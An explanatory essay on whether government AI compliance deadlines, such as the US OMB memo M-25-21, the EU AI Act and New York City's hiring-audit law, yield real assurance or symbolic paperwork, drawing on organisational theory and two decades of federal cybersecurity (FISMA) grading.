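# Do AI compliance deadlines produce real assurance or only paperwork?

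## What AI compliance deadlines ask for and what would count as assurance

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply a list of safeguards to their "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, issued this requirement exactly a year earlier in its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

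Governments have started to set compliance deadlines for AI. An AI compliance deadline is the day by which a binding rule, or mandate, requires an organisation to test, document, report on or otherwise control the AI systems it builds or uses. The argument for deadlines is that safety work without one tends to lose out to work that has one. The argument against is that an organisation facing a deadline can complete the paperwork and change nothing else, which sociologists call symbolic compliance. Both surely happen, but we need evidence to tell how often each does and under what kind of rule.

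### The five parts of a mandate

A mandate has five parts: who it covers, what they must do, by when, what proof they must show, and what happens when they fail. The table compares three of those parts across five mandates: the federal memo M-25-21; the EU AI Act, a general law on AI; New York City's Local Law 144, on software that screens job applicants; Colorado's law on automated decisions; and California's SB 53, on developers of the largest AI models. Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before anyone had implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

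| Mandate | Who must comply | Date now in force | Proof they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI, except intelligence agencies | 3 April 2026 | Records of the safeguards for each use, including a signed impact assessment |
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Technical documentation and an assessment that the system conforms to the Act |
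| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to assess candidates for city jobs | 5 July 2023, then a new audit every year | A published summary of an independent bias audit |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits | 1 January 2027 | Technical documentation, notices to consumers, and records kept for three years |
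| California SB 53 | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with the fullest duties for those with revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and risk summaries sent to the state |

Coverage often depends on someone's judgement. OMB counts AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, from traffic control to patient diagnosis. If an agency official decides in writing that one of these uses doesn't meet the definition, the safeguards no longer apply to it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's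 *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company can check for itself whether its model exceeds that threshold. But the legislature conceded in the same act that models from smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

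The duties range from broad to very narrow. OMB requires seven practices for each high-impact use: testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, monitoring after deployment, operator training, human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and a channel for public feedback. New York employers need only a bias audit and a notice to candidates. California makes each large developer write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, so the companies decide much of what the law requires of them.

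Deadlines also take different forms. M-25-21 set a single date for every existing use. Under Local Law 144, an audit expires after twelve months. SB 53 ties much of its timetable to events. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

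A deadline can also take effect before companies have instructions for meeting it. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the rules that explain the law, and companies' duties start that same day. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The EU delayed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards were late, according to the law firm Cooley.

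How much a review proves depends heavily on who does it. Under M-25-21, someone at the same agency who did not work on the system's development reviews the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs the form. New York City requires an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the city does not approve auditors, and it sets no requirements for test data or standard of statistical significance, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

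The consequences of failure vary most here. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, which on paper is the harshest penalty of the five. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and small pilot projects are exempt. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

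California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Until 2030, Colorado must give a company 60 days to cure a violation, where a cure is possible, before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Colorado's attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding, whereas a consumer advocate would object that it is too lenient. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

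### From a date to less harm

A deadline can do good only if it leads an organisation to produce a document, the document records or brings about a safeguard that works, and the safeguard reduces harm. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

The link between a deadline and the document it requires is the easiest to observe. Some agencies miss the deadline, as a handful seem to have done in April, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Lawmakers can also postpone it, or an official can reclassify a system so that no document is due and nobody is recorded as late.

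New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit of their hiring tools, but it "does not require any specific actions based on the results", according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the employer must publish an impact ratio of 0.5 for women, a large gap, but the law does not require it to change the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published ratio might help a rejected applicant who sues, but the audit alone does not protect applicants.

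The same link can break for lack of staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). One official's remark proves little about any particular system, but it points to a failure that no form would reveal, since an agency with too few reviewers can still enter a reviewer's name.

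A safeguard may work as intended and still not reduce the harm. If a hiring tool picked applicants at random, every group would pass at about the same rate over many applicants, and an audit would accurately report impact ratios close to 1. The tool would still be useless, and it would turn away good candidates. Colorado's right to human review is limited in a different way, because it can help only consumers who request it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does set a demanding standard for the review itself, requiring that the reviewer have authority to overturn the decision and not "default to the system output".

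Small losses at each link add up. In a hypothetical example where each of the three links held 80% of the time, a deadline would reduce harm in only about half of the systems it covered (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), even though 80% of the documents arrived on time.

A deadline can also reduce harm without producing any document. An agency that switches off a bad system because it could never pass has done what M-25-21 intended. It files no impact assessment, so a count of completed assessments would miss what may be the memo's most useful effect. Evaluators can just as easily give a deadline too much credit, because AI systems improve quickly and errors may fall that year for unrelated reasons.

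### Assurance, compliance metrics and outcome measures

Three terms keep these things apart.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system behaves as its developer or user claims, based on evidence that could have shown otherwise. A compliance metric is a number or grade for how fully an organisation has met a rule's requirements. An outcome measure tracks the harm or benefit that the rule aims to change, such as breaches, injuries or wrongful decisions.

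Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag fraudulent claims. The share of its high-impact systems with signed assessments is a compliance metric, even if all twelve have them. The number of honest claimants who lost their payments last year is an outcome measure. For assurance, the office might decide what error rate would make it withdraw the system, then test it on a thousand old claims whose correct answers are already known. Passing would provide some assurance because the system could have failed.

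A little probability shows how much. Suppose an outsider starts out undecided, at 50%, on whether an organisation's safeguards really work. New evidence shifts the odds by a factor:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the safeguards work) ÷ P(evidence, if they exist only on paper)

An outsider who starts with a 50% estimate that an organisation's safeguards work learns little from a completed form. If 95% of organisations with working safeguards file a complete form on time, and 90% of those whose safeguards exist only on paper do too, a completed form multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, and raises the estimate to 51%. (These figures are invented, but forms are not hard to fill in.) A missing form multiplies the odds by 5 ÷ 10 and lowers the estimate to 33%. If working safeguards pass a real test 90% of the time and paper ones 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5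 and raises the estimate from 50% to 82%.

A missing form is therefore much stronger evidence than a completed one. Deadlines for submitting forms are probably better at finding organisations that did nothing than at confirming that the rest did something. The value of the test depends on its conditions. If the organisation chooses easy cases, or repeats the test until it passes, the 20% rises towards 90% and the test becomes little more informative than a form. M-25-21 requires testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes, but it sets no common pass mark.

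Completion rates cannot show whether deadlines work, because a government would report 100% of assessments complete whether every agency had made its AI safe or every agency had copied the same template. If deadlines produce assurance, some systems should fail their tests, and their owners should repair or retire them. Outside testers should get roughly the results that the organisations reported. Safeguards should still be running six months after the deadline, and harm should fall further among systems under the mandate than among similar systems outside it.

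If deadlines mainly produce paperwork, we would expect nearly every system to pass, often with identically worded documents. We would also expect officials to reclassify systems in the weeks before the deadline, outside checkers to find faults that the organisations' own reports left out, and the level of harm to stay the same. Some findings will remain ambiguous. For example, a wave of shutdowns could mean that the tests caught dangerous systems, or that some useful systems were not worth the paperwork.

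### Where the evidence can come from

AI mandates are too new for there to be long-run data on harm. New York began enforcing its law, the oldest of the five, in July 2023. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and the main duties under the Colorado and EU laws have yet to begin. Injuries and wrongful decisions take years to surface and count, so most of the long-run evidence comes from older kinds of regulation.

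The longest comparable record in the US government is in cybersecurity. Since 2002, the federal law FISMA has required agencies to report on their security every year and undergo independent evaluations. Two decades of grades can show whether scores rose and whether security improved with them, but there is no comparison group because the law covered every agency. Statistical studies across many organisations can test whether better compliance scores go with less harm, but a careful organisation may both score well and have fewer accidents without one causing the other.

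Investigations of disasters that followed a clean audit can show in detail which step failed, but because they start from failures, they cannot show how often audits succeed. Before-and-after studies of fixed deadlines come closest to measuring the effect of the deadline itself, provided that nothing else important changed at the same time. Randomised trials avoid that problem because chance decides which organisations get an inspection or a stricter auditor, but they usually test the inspection or audit and seldom the deadline.

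Theory and interviews also help to explain the numbers. Theory can predict when an organisation will prefer producing a document to changing its conduct, but not how often this happens. Interviews with compliance staff and auditors can show what people did in the last weeks before a deadline, as far as they are willing to say.

The first AI compliance records are direct evidence about AI, but so far they mostly show whether deadlines produced documents, with a few independent checks on whether those documents were accurate. Other tests examine whether AI compliance metrics track real harm. Findings from older fields need some caution when applied to AI. An auditor can check whether a computer has the latest security update, but it is much harder to check whether a fraud detector treats honest claimants fairly. If forms proved a poor guide in cybersecurity, they are therefore unlikely to be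 a better one for AI.

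## Theories of why rules produce documents instead of results

Sociologists explained empty paperwork long before anyone regulated AI, and their explanation does not depend on managers being dishonest. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes when researchers kept finding that staff ignored them.

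### Structure as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations can gain legitimacy by adopting formal structure, meaning official offices, positions and procedures. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations adopt it because it coordinates work well. Governments, courts, professions and the public come to regard certain structures as the proper way to run a school or a hospital. The legitimacy an organisation gains by adopting them brings it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures do any good. A firm with the standard programme can also more easily answer a charge of negligence.

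Staff struggle to follow official rules because general rules fit particular cases badly (a government curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room) and rules from different authorities conflict. Managers who enforced all of them would slow the work down and create a public record of how badly the rules fit. If they refused the rules, cut themselves off from outsiders, admitted that the structure doesn't work, or promised to reform it later, they would lose support. So they keep the official structure and let people do the work in their own way, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers count activities instead of results (in the essay's words, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), and goals become vague.

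Inspection threatens this arrangement because day-to-day work depends on people assuming that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, while an inspector has to assume that someone may not be. Organisations therefore keep inspections few and ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud, since people who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things work out. If Meyer and Rowan are right, an agency with an empty impact assessment may still have careful engineers whose checks aren't recorded on any form.

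They also said that ceremony should stop where outsiders can easily judge what an organisation produces, because managers there have to keep the rules and the work closely matched. A buyer or a government inspector can examine a car, and a bad car can discredit its maker, but nobody can examine a high-school graduate in the same way. AI systems differ in the same way. Anyone can check software that reads licence plates against the photographs, but when software ranks job applicants, nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have performed. On this theory, the same testing rule should change conduct in the first case and become ceremony in the second.

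That difference need not be permanent. Meyer and Rowan describe how American schools moved from specific training, which outsiders judged strictly, to vaguer services, which outsiders judged by certificates. Presumably the shift can also go the other way if someone invents a good test. The essay argues from examples, mostly schools, hospitals and government offices, and does not test its claims, so it gives a reason to expect decoupling but doesn't show how common it is.

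### How a vague law comes to mean what firms already do

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations respond to pressure from legislation. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman traced personnel practices at 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Employers responded by giving workers more formal due process.

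Her 1992 paper, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a larger nationwide survey of 346 organisations to model how employers created visible signs of compliance after the 1964 Act, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules, and how those signs became standard. The survey is good evidence about the spread of offices and rules but much weaker evidence about discrimination, because an employer can open an office and still promote the same kinds of people as before.

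Edelman's theory names three features of a law that invite this response. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Organizations and Law* (2024), they are ambiguous wording, rules about procedure more than results, and weak enforcement. The mechanism then runs in a loop:

1. Employers do not know what would satisfy a judge, so they ask personnel specialists and lawyers, who recommend something visible, such as a grievance procedure.
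2. Other employers copy any procedure that survives a legal challenge.
3. A worker sues, and the employer points to the procedure. The judge has no agreed measure of discrimination to apply, and sees that respectable employers all have such a procedure.
4. Some judges accept it as evidence of a sufficient effort to comply, and the next employer learns that the procedure is enough.

Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that the people a law regulates end up supplying its meaning. In 1999, she and two co-authors studied the last steps of this process and found that courts do not always accept that meaning, since some still held employers liable. Her book *Working Law* (2016) describes the whole process. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay on financial regulation, takes three causes from the book: ambiguous law, no clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants.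 It adds that powerful banks can influence a law twice, first by lobbying over the text and then by settling what counts as compliance.

AI mandates have most of these features. If many agencies buy the same consultant's impact assessment template, an auditor trying to judge what a reasonable assessment looks like will see that template everywhere.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, pointed out that US organisations can reduce or remove their liability, in fields from environmental to securities law, by showing that they have an "effective" internal compliance structure. She found little evidence that such structures prevent misconduct, and a growing body of evidence that they do not. If judges cannot tell a cosmetic programme from a working one, both reduce liability equally, and the cosmetic one is cheaper. Krawiec's argument is weaker where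 a judge or regulator can look at results, because a programme that visibly fails should not reduce liability.

### Two gaps between a rule and its purpose

So far "symbolic compliance" has covered two different failures, which Bromley and Powell (2012) separated in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In a policy-practice gap, an organisation does not carry out its policy. In a means-ends gap, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

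A hypothetical city housing office uses AI to rank families for emergency flats. Its policy requires an impact assessment before every update, including a test on 500 past applications. In the week of the deadline, a manager with no spare staff copies last year's figures into this year's form. This is a policy-practice gap, and an auditor who asked for the test data would find it in an afternoon.

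Now suppose the staff run the test properly every time. It shows that the AI's rankings agree with caseworkers' past decisions in 96% of cases. But for years the caseworkers had underrated families who moved between relatives' sofas, because those families never appeared in shelter records. The AI repeats the mistake, and the test counts it as correct. This is a means-ends gap, and an auditor who compares the office's policy with its practice will find nothing wrong.

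Bromley and Powell argue that demands for accountability and transparency now push organisations to do what their policies promise. Under AI deadlines, stricter checking may get rid of the copied form but leave the bad test in place, so that a mandate looks increasingly successful while the same families go without a flat. It could even make things worse, because uniform checklists and stiff penalties lead everyone to do the same thing and leave little room for a caseworker who doubts the shelter records to try a different test. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, argues that researchers have to look past whether companies carry out their programmes to what the programmes do to society and the environment.

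Gaps between policy and practice also have more than one cause. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies that faced identical pressures. Some managers departed from policy on purpose, typically where outsiders knew much less than the company did. Others drifted away from it because outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers could not agree on what to do. More inspection should help against deliberate departures, but it does little for a company that is muddling through, which needs clearer and more consistent demands.

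### What auditors can check and what managers reward

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why audits can turn into ritual. Auditors can rarely judge the quality of teaching or surgery directly, so they check the organisation's own controls, such as whether a procedure exists, whether someone followed it and whether someone signed. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors can check, which makes the work easier to audit without necessarily improving it.

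New York City's hiring law, for example, requires an impact ratio that any auditor can verify. Finding out whether a tool picks people who do the job well would take years of follow-up and data on rejected applicants that no employer has. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu named the broader concern in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warning that audits without clear standards can lend cover to harmful systems. Records still have a use that Power's argument can obscure. If an AI system injures someone, a dated log of who approved it and on what evidence may be the only way for an investigator to reconstruct what happened.

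The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related conclusion in 1991 by analyzing incentives rather than ritual. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest.

A small example shows the size of the effect. A team has 10 days to spend on safety: *d* days on documents and *t* days on testing. The team values the result at

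*a*√*d* + *b*√*t*, with *d* + *t* = 10

The square roots mean that each extra day on a task adds less than the day before. The weights *a* and *b* represent how much the team gains from each task, in pay, praise or satisfaction. The team gains most when it splits its time so that *d* ÷ *t* = (*a* ÷ *b*)².

Before any mandate, the team cares more about testing, say *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. It spends 2 days on documents and 8 on tests. Then a deadline arrives, the agency's leaders start asking about overdue forms, and *a* rises to 4. Now the team spends 8 days on documents and 2 on tests. If *t* days of testing uncover about 10√*t* faults, the number of faults that the team finds falls from 28 to 14. The value of the documents, measured on the same square-root scale, doubles. (The numbers are invented, but the direction does not depend on them.)

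Managers can restore testing by checking it as closely as the forms. Raising *b* to 8 brings back the original split. They can also check the forms less closely, or give the two tasks to different people, which Holmström and Milgrom recommended for work that is hard to measure. If they only add time and leave the weights at 4 and 2, the team would need 40 days before it spent 8 of them on testing again.

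All this assumes that documents and tests compete. If nobody can complete the form without running a serious test, rewarding the form also rewards the test, and the problem goes away. Much therefore depends on how hard the form is to fill in without doing the work. M-25-21 sets no common pass mark, so a one-day test can fill the same box as an eight-day one.

### The case for deadlines

A defender of deadlines would first dispute the model's assumption of 10 days, because many teams would spend no time on safety without a mandate. If a mandate makes such a team spend 10 days, 8 of them on forms, the team still tests for 2 days and finds 14 faults instead of none. In the model, deadlines look harmful only for organisations that were already careful.

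Deadlines also help people inside an organisation who want the work done. A safety manager can make a stronger case for two more staff by naming the day on which the agency will be in breach.

Legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell treated deadlines as a means of controlling agencies in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008). US courts can order an agency to take an action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. If Congress has set no date, a plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the delay is unreasonable, and agencies can often justify it. If Congress has set one, the plaintiff mostly needs to show that it has passed. M-25-21 is not a statute, so its AI deadlines lack this force and are enforced mainly by OMB and the agencies themselves.

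A deadline also limits one of the evasions that Meyer and Rowan described, the promise of reform. An organisation can say for years that its testing programme is on the way, but only until the deadline arrives. If legislators postpone the deadline, as the EU did, the organisation can keep making the promise. A fixed date also shows which organisations have filed nothing.

Apart from the pull towards paperwork, the main argument against deadlines is that they displace other work. Staff who work on a task with a deadline neglect tasks without one, which may matter more. Officials also make worse decisions when they are rushed. And a judge can easily tell whether a document arrived on time but not whether it is any good, so the easiest part of the duty to enforce is the part a document can satisfy. Theory cannot show how large these effects are, so measuring them requires before-and-after studies.

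### How a symbolic office can gain power

The pessimists' account tends to overlook what happens after a firm sets up an office for show. The office still has staff, and some of them will want to do the job. *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2017) examines whether firms adopt diversity programmes for show.

Kalev and Dobbin's earlier paper, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), suggests one way internal compliance officers can gain power. It contrasts two ways of enforcing the same law. A lawsuit makes discrimination expensive and leaves the employer to work out a response. In a compliance review, federal officials examine an employer's hiring and promotion practices, aiming to change the routines that may produce discrimination. The office that ran these reviews could not sue, but it could bar a firm from government contracts. Such reviews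 let a compliance officer tell the boss that an outsider will look at how the firm actually hires.

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, apply the same question to AI ethics offices. They call an office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not do so, even if its members mean well. To judge whether an office is symbolic, they use a theory of power from organisation studies. An office has power if it meets three conditions to some degree: it copes with uncertainty that matters to the organisation, others cannot easily replace it, and the organisation's main work would suffer quickly if the office closed.

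Google's external AI ethics council, announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, would have had little power. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year to give advice that engineers were free to ignore. Closing such an office hurts a company only if someone is pressing the company on ethics. Biddle and colleagues name three possible sources of pressure: customers and the public, governments, and people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or scarce engineers. They cite the EU AI Act as an example of government pressure. On this view, a binding mandate may give a decorative ethics office real power, because the company then needs the office to stay out of trouble.

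Two of the article's questions are especially useful to an outsider: can the office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? The article also warns that power is not enough. An office may be too small for the company, managers may use its power to cover up misconduct, or it may approve systems without review when decision-makers are anxious to meet a launch deadline. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the article's claim that an office with power is always effective to some degree. Power seems closer to necessary than sufficient, and even its necessity is debatable, since the article concedes that a powerless office might change a few researchers' minds by putting up posters.

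They also suggest that a company that advertises its commitment to ethics takes on an obligation to answer detailed questions about it in good faith. If it answers with marketing copy, or not at all, outsiders have some reason to think the commitment is for show, although a busy company may ignore a sincere letter. Still, the questions create pressure that can strengthen the office that has to answer them. California goes further by fining developers that break their published frameworks, which makes those commitments enforceable, but a developer that expects fines may promise less.

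### When each theory predicts real change

| Theory | Real change is likely when | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonial structure | Outsiders can easily judge the system's output | Rules change conduct more for plate readers than for hiring tools |
| Legal endogeneity | The law defines the result it wants, and regulators do not accept common practice as proof | Where the law is vague, documents converge on a template and auditors accept it |
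| Cosmetic compliance | Leniency depends on results, not on having a programme | Firms with approved programmes offend as often as others |
| Means-ends gap | The required practice really does prevent the harm | Harm stays level even where auditors confirm that staff did the work |
| Auditability | Auditors test the system itself, not only the records | Outside tests contradict clean audits that relied on records |
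| Rewarded task | Someone checks the testing as closely as the forms | Time spent on testing falls as the deadline approaches |
| Deadlines as control | The date brings money and staff, and someone enforces it | Organisations that had done nothing begin testing |
| Empowered office | The office can stop a project, and outsiders press the company | The office has blocked or changed real systems |

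The theories disagree most about the effects of stricter enforcement. Those who see deadlines as a tool of control expect more change when officials punish lateness. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts the opposite for careful organisations if officials punish only late forms, because the penalty raises the reward for paperwork but not for testing. Bromley and Powell's distinction suggests a third result, in which staff do everything the rule requires but the rate of harm stays the same.

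## Two decades of federal cybersecurity grades

Congress largely replaced FISMA in 2014 but kept the abbreviation and the yearly cycle of reports and evaluations. The results have been graded for most of the time since 2002. The grades have mostly gone up, but it is much harder to tell whether security has improved with them.

### How agencies report and what Congress graded

Every quarter, an agency's chief information officer answers hundreds of questions from OMB about the agency's defences. Once a year the agency's inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but independently of its managers, evaluates the security programme or hires a firm to do it. OMB then reports to Congress on the whole government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described this cycle in *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics*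 (2024). OMB sets the dates in a new memo each year, such as *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025).

In the early years a committee of the House of Representatives converted the reports into letter grades. For fiscal 2005, which ended on 30 September 2005, the government got a D+ overall. *Feds Again Flunk Network Security* (Mark, 2006) reported that 13 of the 24 graded agencies got a D or an F. The Department of Homeland Security got its third F in a row, and the Defense Department fell from a D to an F. For fiscal 2006 the overall grade rose to a C-.

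According to House Oversight Committee Republicans' *FISMA Grades*, the committee gave each agency up to 100 points based on what the agency and its inspector general had reported to OMB. The points covered yearly testing, plans for fixing known weaknesses, certification of systems, secure configuration, incident detection and response, staff training, and an inventory of systems. For many questions, the score depended on how much of a task the agency had completed. Completing 50% or less could earn no points, a middling share earned some, and 96% or more earned all of them.

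One question covered the share of known weaknesses that an agency had entered in its "plan of action", a list of weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. An agency that listed every weakness and repaired none could get full marks on that question. Raising the share from 10% to 50% earned no points, while going from 95% to 96% earned the last few, although the first increase had probably taken far more work.

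The improvement from D+ to C- may also have been as small as one point, since a D+ ran from 67 to 69 points on the committee's scale and a C- from 70 to 73. The committee credited many agencies with certifying more of their systems and keeping an inventory. But it noted that inspectors general still found weaknesses in how agencies certified systems, and it listed some agencies' reports of few or no security incidents as a reporting problem.

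### Signatures and tests

Certification drew much of the early criticism. To certify a system, staff documented its controls and a senior official signed to accept the remaining risk. Bruce Brody, a former security official at the Energy and Veterans Affairs departments, warned in February 2006 that an agency with a high grade might have "a lot of compliance" without being very secure, according to Nextgov's *Security experts fault FISMA paperwork*. He had seen agencies produce lots of paperwork that did not always lead to repairs. He wanted OMB to give credit for continuous scanning of systems, which he thought could replace much of the paperwork.

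Tom Davis, who had sponsored FISMA and chaired the committee that gave out the grades, replied that it was short-sighted to treat the law as a "paperwork exercise", because agencies hold so much personal information about citizens. That is a good reason to protect the data, but it doesn't answer Brody's complaint that the paperwork often failed to do so. But Brody's evidence was mostly personal observation. Low grades also gave Congress more information than he acknowledged, because an agency without a complete list of its systems can't be protecting all of them, however good its other paperwork is.

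The gap between signing and testing persisted after the letter grades ended. GAO found that in fiscal 2022 the 23 large civilian agencies had a signed "authority to operate", the modern form of certification, for 95% of their 6,218 systems. Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, had tested 318 of those systems, or 5%. Red teams are expensive, and not every system needs one.

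### The State Department's scanners

The State Department tried something close to what Brody wanted. Federal rules at the time required agencies to repeat each certification at least every three years. John Streufert, then State's chief information security officer, told Congress that the department had spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of certification documents. Such a document describes a system as it was at the time of writing, but the system's software and settings keep changing.

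Streufert's team built a programme called iPost, which collected scans of the department's Windows computers every few days or weeks instead of every few years. Each weakness, such as a missing security patch or an out-of-date virus scanner, added points to a computer's score, and more dangerous weaknesses added more points. Computers that stopped sending data also collected points, which reduced the incentive to switch off the scanner. iPost averaged the points across each embassy or office and gave the site a letter grade. Congress had also given letter grades, but the main way for embassy staff to raise an iPost grade was to fix the computers.

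State reported that its measured risk fell by nearly 90% in the first year. In its audit, *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application, but Key Challenges Remain* (2011), GAO agreed that iPost had improved security by giving officials fuller and faster information about weaknesses and a reason to fix them. More than half of the 40 people who answered GAO's survey said the scores helped them decide what to fix first.

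The auditors also found serious limits. iPost scored only Windows computers and left out other equipment on the same network. Its ten scoring components covered many but not all of the important controls, and the department could not show how well the points reflected the threats it faced. Some of the data was late or incomplete. The 90% fall in points is therefore good evidence that administrators repaired the faults on iPost's list, but it does not show whether fewer intruders got in.

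The approach spread anyway. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian agencies' networks, runs a programme begun in 2012 that gives agencies monitoring tools and feeds the results to a shared dashboard. In fiscal 2023 the programme began filing some FISMA figures automatically, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023*. Automation removes the temptation to round figures up, but people still have to choose which figures to collect.

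### Nine small systems and one large one

OMB now scores agencies itself, and an agency with the best possible result on every metric gets 100. Many of the metrics count systems, and officials at one agency gave GAO an example of how badly those counts can mislead.

Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine of them consist of a single server, and each server encrypts its stored data. The tenth consists of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data and encrypt none of it. OMB asks how many systems encrypt stored data, so the agency reports nine out of ten:

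9 ÷ 10 = 90% of systems

9 ÷ 100,009 ≈ 0.009% of devices

The agency's report is accurate, but only about one device in 11,000 has encryption. If the agency had encrypted the large system instead of the nine small ones, it would have protected 99.99% of its devices but reported 10%, because the reported figure is the share of systems encrypted.

The metric also encourages officials to start with the easiest systems. Someone who has to raise the percentage before the end of the quarter will do the nine servers first, because each adds ten points and takes perhaps a day, while the large system might take years and add the same ten points.

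Counting devices would be better but still crude, since an empty laptop would count as much as a server with a million tax records. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation for a real agency from the percentage alone. In fiscal 2022 the civilian agencies encrypted stored data on 79% of their systems, which could mean they had protected most of their sensitive data or very little of it. Completion rates for AI impact assessments have the same weakness, because a trial chatbot for ten clerks and a model that screens every benefits claim in the country each count as one system.

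### Maturity ratings

Inspectors general use a different scale. They rate each of several functions of an agency's programme, such as protecting systems and detecting attacks, on five levels, and then judge the whole programme effective or not effective.

| Level | Name | What the inspector general has found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to problems as they come |
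| 2 | Defined | Written policies that staff do not follow consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency measures whether its policies work and changes them when needed |
| 5 | Optimized | The policies are routine and keep up with new threats |

OMB treats level 4 of this scale as effective. The scale is better designed than the old letter grades. An agency at level 2 has what Bromley and Powell call a policy-practice gap, and to move from level 3 to level 4, an agency must at least examine whether its policies achieve anything. But it reaches level 4 by collecting and using evidence about its defences, and no level depends on how often intruders get through.

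By this standard, most agencies have failed every year. GAO found that inspectors general rated no more than 8 of the 23 civilian agencies effective in any year from fiscal 2017 to 2022. Five were rated effective in 2021, and eight in both 2022 and 2023. All five that passed in 2021 were small or medium-sized, including the National Science Foundation, whose officials thought that being small helped. So the ratings may partly measure how hard an agency is to run.

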